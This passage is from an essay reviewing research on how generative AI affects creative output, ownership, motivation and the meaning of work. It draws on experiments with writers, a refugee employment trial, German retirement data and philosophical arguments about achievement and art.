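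The experiment in Venice also casts doubt on whether the participants became more creative. Asking ChatGPT for ideas helped mainly because people then used more of its wording in their texts. People who had access to ChatGPT but never used it did no better than those without access, though those who chose not to use it may have differed in other ways. The higher scores are therefore good evidence of what people can produce with ChatGPT but weak evidence of what they can do alone.

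The loss of variety is harder to measure. Doshi and Hauser represented each story's meaning as a list of numbers, then scored its similarity to the average of the other stories in its group from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These changes are small on the full scale, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Some later papers misread the first figure and describe the stories as 10.7% more similar.

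Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, argued that the sameness came from the design of the experiment, in which everyone writing on the same topic received ideas from an identical prompt. When they ran such a prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had the model invent ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes and write plots as each of them. Plots by different characters averaged 83. Writers who received these varied plots produced stories no more alike than those of unaided writers. The study had only 97 writers, about a third as many as the original, so it could have missed a small rise in similarity. It still shows that a fair part of the sameness depends on how people use AI.

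But most people do not set up ten characters before asking for an idea, and other research finds that similar ideas are common. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants, mostly using models from 2024 or earlier. People with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than unaided people, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied. AI alone did about as well as people alone.

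Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories. This harm is part of the fear of replacement because it concerns the value of human expression. But it doesn't have to affect any individual writer, and a reader would notice it only by reading widely.

### Pride, ownership and motivation

How people feel about work they have made with AI depends heavily on what they did themselves. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

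- **Confirmation:** ChatGPT came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited, and the student could only approve or reject the results.
- **Human creativity:** the student came up with the idea and the outline, and ChatGPT drafted and edited.
- **Copilot:** the student and ChatGPT worked together on every stage.

All three groups took about the same time, so giving up control didn't save the students time. The confirmation group's stories were rated lower than the copilot group's, and its members were less satisfied with the process than the other two groups. Their sense that they could achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. Some felt removed from the story, and one was "far from proud of" the result. The group's stories were also the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.71 when students supplied the idea and outline,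 and 0.65 without AI.

The finding on pride is less secure than the one on satisfaction. It comes from a language model's analysis of the students' essays about the experience, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing ten themes. Still, it fits other research on psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. According to the review in *Vibe Interventions* (2026), people feel less ownership of text they write with AI, and having more influence over the text restores some of it, but personalising the output does not. Earlier work cited in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people feel less ownership of AI-made poems than of AI-made emails. This is consistent with Joanna Maciejewska's complaint, since people probably care more about taking pride in a poem than in an email.

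People can enjoy creative work less even when AI improves the result. Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025), in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, gave 225 university students a creative writing task. Those who used ChatGPT found the task easier and scored higher for creativity, but they enjoyed the task less and saw less value in it. The gain in creativity is less certain than the loss of enjoyment, because the researchers used ChatGPT to score the work, while the students reported their own enjoyment.

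The loss may carry over to work that people do alone afterwards. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with about 3,500 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Participants did writing tasks, such as a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second without it, while others did both unaided. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports that intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%. The researchers' explanation is that people who don't feel in charge of the result stop feeling connected to the work. A simpler explanation is that any task seems more tedious after an easier version of it, in which case the boredom might soon pass.

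In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, people's wish to do the work fell, which bears more on the loss of purpose than on the decline of abilities. Ability could also decline if bored people practise less, but the reported results concern how people felt, not how well they could write a month later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* gives more direct evidence on ability. Students performed better with ChatGPT but retained less and felt less ownership of what they produced. Learning to draw also takes practice, which students miss if they let a program do the exercises. The results therefore give some support to the majority of Americans who expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, though they come from a different skill.

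### From volunteers to working artists

Because these experiments assigned people at random, they can show that a way of working caused a change in the stories or in the writers' feelings. Comparing artists who use AI with those who refuse it couldn't show this, because the two groups differ in many other ways. But most participants were students or paid online volunteers with no special interest in writing. Doshi and Hauser note that they didn't study professional writers, and the highly creative people in their sample, who most resembled professionals, gained almost nothing from AI's ideas. The average gain of 8% in novelty is therefore a poor guide to what a published novelist would get from a chatbot.

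The experiments also take away artists' usual choice to stop working in a way they find dispiriting. Hosanagar and Ahn, for example, forbade the confirmation group to contribute ideas. The results apply best to people who can't afford to stop, such as an illustrator whose clients now pay only for the time it takes to touch up AI pictures. That illustrator's worries about meaning and jobs are hard to separate, because clients' low pay is why the illustrator accepts duller work.

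Artists also put more of themselves into their work than students writing stories for course credit do, so losing control could hurt them more. In *TombWriter* (2026), all five writers who used an AI co-writing tool considered the finished story theirs, but several said it didn't sound like them. One said the characters no longer behaved as they did in the writer's head. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but most ownership surveys don't separate owning a story from hearing one's own voice in it. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) describes a different view, common among artists, that AI is a medium like the camera and that they make the work their own by selecting and reworking what it produces. Artists who see it this way may feel no loss.

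Short experiments are least able to test the fear that using AI will erode people's abilities. Hosanagar and Ahn's students had 105 minutes with ChatGPT, whereas an illustrator might use an AI image program every working day for years. The illustrator's skills could slowly fade, or the illustrator could become better at judging composition while getting worse at drawing hands. To find out, researchers would need to test the same artists' unaided work repeatedly over several years and compare it with the work of similar artists who had kept drawing without AI.

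## What work gives people besides income

An illustrator who loses commissions to an image program loses income, and may also lose pride, company and a reason to get up in the morning. Researchers can test how much these other losses matter by giving people the same money without the work and seeing how they feel. Economists have done this in a refugee camp, and German survey records of people who retire after long unemployment allow a less direct test. Neither group consisted of artists, but the results show whether there would still be reason to worry about meaning if the lost income were replaced.

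### Paid work compared with the same money

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran a field experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Bangladesh does not allow these refugees to hold formal jobs, and only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month. The researchers recruited 745 adults in 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks:

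- In 83 blocks, people got a job that paid 150 taka (about $1.77) a day, for three days a week on average.
- In 33 blocks, people got 450 taka a week, the same as the workers earned, for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
- In the other 33 blocks, people got 50 taka a week for answering the same survey.

Four times a day, workers walked around their block and marked on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing, such as napping, eating or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers explained that aid organisations needed accurate information about refugees' lives to provide better services. They estimated that the 450 taka the cash group received at least doubled what a refugee could normally consume in a week.

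The main outcome was an index of seven measures: depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, sense of control and sense of stability. Compared with the group that got 50 taka, the workers' index rose by 0.21 units and the cash group's by 0.06, though the latter could be due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, compared with 0.15 in a separate trial of a year-long counselling programme for refugees in the same camps. Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which are harder to fake than answers about how they feel. Life satisfaction was the exception, since cash raised it as well as work did.

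After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Most of these people turned down 200 taka for answering a short survey and chose the unpaid work instead. Those who did so made up 55% of all the workers in the detailed results, but 66% in the abstract of the version that Hussam and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review*.

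Some workers may have hoped that the job would lead to another. To test this, the researchers gave a random half of the participants a certificate of participation, which made no difference to well-being. Six weeks after the project ended, former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or expect one. Hopes of future work are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the researchers say they can't exclude them.

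The best clue to why work helped is how people rated their own value to their families. Participants gave a 10 to the person who brought the most value to their family, then rated themselves on the same scale. Workers' ratings rose relative to the cash group's, almost entirely because of men, who rated themselves higher when they had a job and lower when they only got cash. Women rated themselves higher in both cases. Well-being also fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each day since a person had last worked, so the activity itself seems to matter as well as the status of having a job. The researchers found little sign that the benefit came from extra company, a fixed schedule or relief from boredom.

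In this camp, replacing the income did not replace most of what the job provided. The result may not carry over to richer places, because the refugees had very little else to do, 78% of them had symptoms of depression at the start, and the job was short, part-time and undemanding. People with more activities and friends might get more out of a cash payment. But if a job that consisted of ticking boxes can give people a sense of worth, then clerks and call-centre staff have something to lose besides pay, just as illustrators do.

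### Unemployed people who feel better once they retire

In *Changing Identity* (2011; later version in the *Economic Journal*, 2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb studied retirement after long-term unemployment, another situation in which income hardly changes. Daily routine also stays much the same, but nobody expects the retired person to have a job any more. Using a German survey that followed people yearly from 1984 to 2009, the researchers compared 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with about 2,100 who had worked until they retired. Everyone rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

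The average rating of people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Among the unemployed, it rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on retirement and then stayed there. The researchers explain this with a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which a person's well-being has two parts:

well-being = value of goods and leisure + value of living up to the norms for one's group

People of working age are expected to have a job, so the part of well-being that depends on meeting this norm is lower for those who don't. The norm doesn't apply to retired people. When an unemployed person retires, this part of their well-being recovers, while the other part barely changes.

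The rise was larger for men. Among people who had not been unemployed earlier in their lives, long-term unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job, while women gained almost nothing extra. This fits the idea of a norm, which was probably stronger for men in those generations. Retired people who had been unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied than those who had not. But many of them had already been less satisfied while they had jobs, so most of this gap probably has other causes.

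Retirement also ends the strain of looking for work and replaces a benefit that depends on rules and officials with a pension for life. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for job search and changes in current income, but this doesn't capture the relief of knowing that the money will keep coming. Their summary for VoxEU, a website for economic research, attributes "the major part" of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment to lost identity, though "a substantial part" would be safer.

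Hetschko and colleagues cite research by Andrew Clark, who found that in Britain the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs is narrower where local unemployment is higher, presumably because the norm is weaker there. The theory therefore implies that if AI put a third of the country out of work, each of those people might feel less ashamed than a single illustrator whose neighbours all still had jobs, although governments would find it much harder to replace the lost income.

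### Jahoda's list of what a job supplies

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known account of why people miss work. In the early 1930s she studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. One woman there said she would be happy to return to the factory, and "not only for the money". Jahoda later argued that besides its obvious function of providing income, a job unintentionally meets five needs that everyone has. It divides up the day and the week, brings people into regular contact with others outside the family, lets them contribute to something larger, gives them standing, and makes them stay active.

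*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combines 106 studies of this theory, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more of each item employed people report than unemployed people. The last column shows how strongly each item is linked to mental health when the other five are held constant. A value of 0.20 means that a person one standard deviation better off on that item has mental health 0.20 standard deviations better.

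| What a job supplies | Advantage of people with jobs over the unemployed | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Income (freedom from financial strain) | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Of the six factors, money has the strongest link to mental health, so a government that replaced lost wages would remove a good part of the harm. The loss of purpose, time structure and status would remain, and together these matter more than money does. These are correlations, and the causation may run partly in the other direction, because depressed people are more likely to lose a job and to feel useless. All six factors together account for only 19% of the differences in mental health between people.

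Paul and colleagues also compared retired people with people who have jobs, and the results help to reconcile Jahoda with the German findings. Retired people report far less social contact and activity than people with jobs, and overall they lack Jahoda's five benefits nearly as much as the unemployed do. The main exception is status, on which they score only 0.16 standard deviations below people with jobs. If unemployed Germans became happier on retiring without gaining company or structure, a likely reason is that they regained status. In the refugee camp, too, people's rank in the family mattered more than company or a timetable.

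People at home looking after a household did not differ significantly from people with jobs on any of the six items. Paul and colleagues suggest that many of them are on parental leave and still feel attached to an employer. A simpler possibility is that an unpaid role can supply much of what a job does, provided that others recognise the role as useful. Either way, pay itself may matter less than having a role that others accept.

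### Jobs that people keep but find less meaningful

Machines can also make work less meaningful for people who keep their jobs and pay. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) matched surveys of workers in 20 European countries with the number of industrial robots in 14 industries, using a statistical method intended to separate the effect of robots from other changes in the same industries. When the number of robots per worker doubled, workers' sense that their work was meaningful fell by 0.9% and their sense of autonomy (freedom to decide how to do the work) by 1%.

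These effects are small, but robots have spread fast. The number of robots per worker rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, and Brookings calculates that this led to a loss of 3.4% in meaning and 4% in autonomy for the average worker. Repetitive jobs accounted for all the loss of autonomy. People who worked independently with computers lost no autonomy, apparently because they controlled the machine. The loss of meaning was about the same whatever tasks people did.

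Industrial robots weld and pack, so their effects on workers are at best a rough guide to the effects of programs that write and draw. The comparison is more useful when it comes to autonomy. In *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care About it*, Nikolova and Cnossen report that autonomy, competence and good relationships account for about 60% of the differences in how meaningful Europeans find their work, while income accounts for little. An illustrator who chooses when to use an image program has more autonomy than one whose agency sends a stream of generated pictures to correct by the evening, and whose job is closer to packing-line work. The philosophers Smids, Nyholm and Berkers conclude in *Robots in the Workplace* that robots can diminish or enhance each of the things that make work meaningful, including skill, recognition and autonomy.

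### Achievement after automation

Surveys record whether people feel that their work has meaning. Some philosophers argue that automation takes away something valuable whether or not people notice. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) hold that a meaningful life depends partly on achieving things, and that four considerations decide how great an achievement is:

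- how valuable the result is
- how far the person, and not luck, brought it about
- how much effort, time and attention the person committed
- whether the person acted voluntarily

A lottery winner has not achieved wealth, because the money came almost entirely from luck. A professional marathon runner may find a race easier than a beginner does, but that ease took years of training.

Automation weakens the first three of these. Take an illustrator who used to paint book covers and now corrects the hands and faces in covers that a program has generated. The cover may be as good as before, but the illustrator contributes only repairs, which are worth less than a painting. The illustrator also no longer decides what the cover looks like, and the job takes an hour instead of a week. Danaher and Nyholm compare workers who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary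 to the show but don't perform. They argue that workers who follow a machine's instructions lose out in a similar way, because they give up independence and creativity, while those who direct the machine lose least. But even those who direct it may have little claim to the result. For example, the people who built AlphaGo did not think of the moves it used to defeat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

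Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that Danaher and Nyholm have shown only that some achievements will disappear. To show that work as a whole will offer fewer, they would need evidence that automation destroys more chances for achievement than it creates, which is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle. Someone who could never draw may now direct a short animated film, and a screenwriter who could not afford a crew may make a whole series. Scripter also thinks that a warehouse worker who follows a computer's route suffers more from a lack of autonomy than from a lack of achievement, since picking parcels off shelves wasn't much of an achievement before.

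Scripter's objection is a good one against a forecast of general decline, but it helps the illustrator less, because gains and losses of achievement, like gains and losses of jobs, can fall on different people. A new animator's first film doesn't restore the value of 20 years spent learning to paint. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that employers could make up for lost achievement by offering more autonomy, training and companionship, though they doubt that good morale would satisfy someone whose only remaining task is to staple papers.

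### Go, chess and the wish to be the best

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one. Danaher and Nyholm open with his story, but it fits their theory less well than they suppose. When Lee played another person, his moves were still his own, the games were as hard as ever, and he played by choice. They consider a win at Go neither good nor bad for the world, so the result had lost no value either. His games still had everything their theory requires for achievement, but he had lost the knowledge that no person or machine could play better.

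People often respond to stories like Lee's by pointing to chess. Computers have been better than the best human players since around the turn of the century, yet people still play against one another, pay for lessons and watch championships. Spectators want to see what a person can do under pressure, just as they watch sprinters although cars are faster. Most players were never going to be the best in the world, so they lost nothing when computers overtook the champions. This suggests that most people who draw or write for pleasure can keep enjoying it, and that Lee's reaction is more likely among those who had built their identity on being exceptional.

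But chess has advantages that illustration lacks. Players can't use computer help during games, and organisers check for cheating. Chess audiences pay to watch people compete, so a perfect game between two programs is no substitute. A company that wants a picture of a handshake for its website doesn't care how hard it was to make. The comparison works for artists whose followers value them as people, but even there, illustrators on Pixiv lost bookmarks when AI pictures of the same characters arrived. Professional chess also supports very few players, so a craft that survived in the same way might pay only a few stars.

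### Art as choices and as communication

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues that programs such as ChatGPT can't make art because art results from making a great many choices. By his estimate, a writer makes roughly one choice per word, or about 10,000 in a 10,000-word story. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one of them, which is derivative. Chiang also argues that the large and small choices in good work depend on each other, so writing the sentences is more than carrying out decisions made in the prompt.

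Chiang accepts that someone who exercised fine control over an AI-generated image would deserve to be called an artist. The film director Bennett Miller, for example, generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, revising repeatedly, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. But Chiang expects companies to sell tools that give users a lot in return for very little effort, which is the opposite of what an artist needs. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, a 2025 interview from the Center for Digital Humanities, he still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, because a writer's medium is sentences and he could not see how a program would give more control over them.

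The argument has held up poorly as a prediction about quality. Chiang described AI fiction in 2024 as terrible, yet in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, even trained writers preferred a fine-tuned model's passages to those of human imitators. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied within a week that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. He thought artists had every reason to be angry, but that their arguments did not always make sense or help to defend them. Artists who rely on the claim that machines can only produce bland work will lose the argument when a better model appears.

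Chiang's second argument is that art is communication between people, and a program has nothing it wants to communicate. His example is a Google advertisement in which a father has AI write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Nobody expects such a letter to be well written, and the girl's own version would probably have resembled countless others, but it would have mattered to her and the athlete because she meant it. A person's "I'm sorry" matters for the same reason, although millions of people have said it before. If this is right, better programs can't make a heartfelt letter worthless.

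This is reassuring for the many people who already create without pay. Most of the creative writing that people do with Claude is personal, and Chiang ended a talk at Princeton by urging his listeners to make something meaningful to themselves or to someone else. People can do that without a client. But the experiments on writing with AI suggest that people need to take part in the making to get much out of it.

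Chiang's argument still has two difficulties. Readers can value a letter for being heartfelt only if they know or believe that a person wrote it, and most people can no longer tell. Much paid creative work was also never communication in Chiang's sense. A freelancer describing garden hoses for a retailer, for example, isn't expressing a personal message. Chiang concedes that some writing simply needs to exist, and says that nobody can blame people for using tools to speed it up. Clients for that kind of writing have been leaving Upwork. His argument therefore supports the kind of art that seldom paid well, but offers little support for the commercial work that has funded it.

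### If machines did everything better

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which machines do every job better than people and everyone is rich. The usual advice to take up hobbies would no longer quite work there, because many leisure activities are also partly work. People garden to have a nice garden, exercise to be fit and study to know things, and in Bostrom's world a machine or a pill could deliver the same results without the effort. The worry about meaning would then reach far beyond jobs and art. Bostrom argues that some purposes would survive. People could still enjoy an activity for itself, or adopt a goal that rules out help, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole with clubs. Some goals also need a particular person, as when a daughter wants her father at her concert and would not accept even a better substitute.

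John Danaher, who co-wrote the achievement argument, reached a similar view in earlier work, which Scripter summarises. If machines take over the search for knowledge and the solving of moral problems, people will be left mainly with games and the enjoyment of beauty, and Danaher thinks they could lead meaningful lives that way. On both accounts, contrary to the usual worry, creative work would be among the last things to lose its point. In a fully automated world, a painter would have more reason to carry on than an accountant, because people can make art for its own sake and for one another.

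That world is not the present one, in which people still need wages and most of their neighbours work. But some people today live without jobs and without poverty, and many of them are content. The German retirees who had worked until they stopped were, on average, exactly as satisfied afterwards, though 31% became more satisfied and 31% less. Yet these were people over 50 who had told the survey that they did not intend to work again. They had finished their careers, and everyone around them agreed that they had earned a rest. Unemployed people had the same free hours, but nobody had told them that they were entitled to that time, and Jahoda wrote, in a passage quoted in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, that they "do not enjoy their 'leisure'".

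Others reply that much paid work has little meaning to lose. Ghia and colleagues found that nearly every job includes tasks that feel pointless, and few people would choose to process loan applications if they had a private income. But workers tend to see more meaning in their jobs than outsiders do. Hussam and colleagues cite research by Soffia, Wood and Burchell, who found that 94% of workers in occupations that sociologists consider useless or alienating regard their work as meaningful. Some of these people may be protecting their pride, but the refugees who turned down money to go on ticking boxes for nothing did more than say they liked the work. Abolishing a dull job can therefore take away something its holder values and an observer would not see. The reply also doesn't apply to illustrators, who had already found the work they wanted.

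### Standing that came from selling a craft

The evidence is somewhat reassuring for most of the people who told Elon University's pollsters that they feared a loss of purpose and dignity. People who lose one job and find another recover their income, routine and place among those who work. People who draw for pleasure can go on drawing. The hardest case is someone, such as a portrait painter, session musician or literary translator, who earned both money and standing from a craft and can no longer sell it.

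A fee paid this person's rent and showed that a stranger wanted the work enough to give something up for it. A monthly government payment can cover the rent, but it doesn't show that anyone wants the work. The men in the refugee camp who received money without a job had as much to spend as the workers, but they thought less of their own place in the family. An amateur's friends may sincerely admire a painting, but their praise is weaker evidence than a fee because they would probably have been polite about a worse one.

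A new job elsewhere would restore the painter's standing as someone who works, but not as a painter. The German study can measure only the first kind of standing, because it distinguishes only between having a job and not having one. How much losing the second kind hurts is uncertain. The refugees had no profession in the camp to lose, and Paul and colleagues compare people with and without jobs, not people who have had to change trades. Evidence on laid-off craftsmen who kept their old income would be more useful, but hardly anyone gets full pay for a craft that customers have stopped buying.

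Age probably matters. A 62-year-old translator who gives up when commissions stop coming can call it retirement, and the German results suggest that the label alone may help. A 32-year-old who retrains and translates poems in the evenings can keep the income and some of the pleasure, but can't call the change retirement and has to find another answer to what the years of practice were for.
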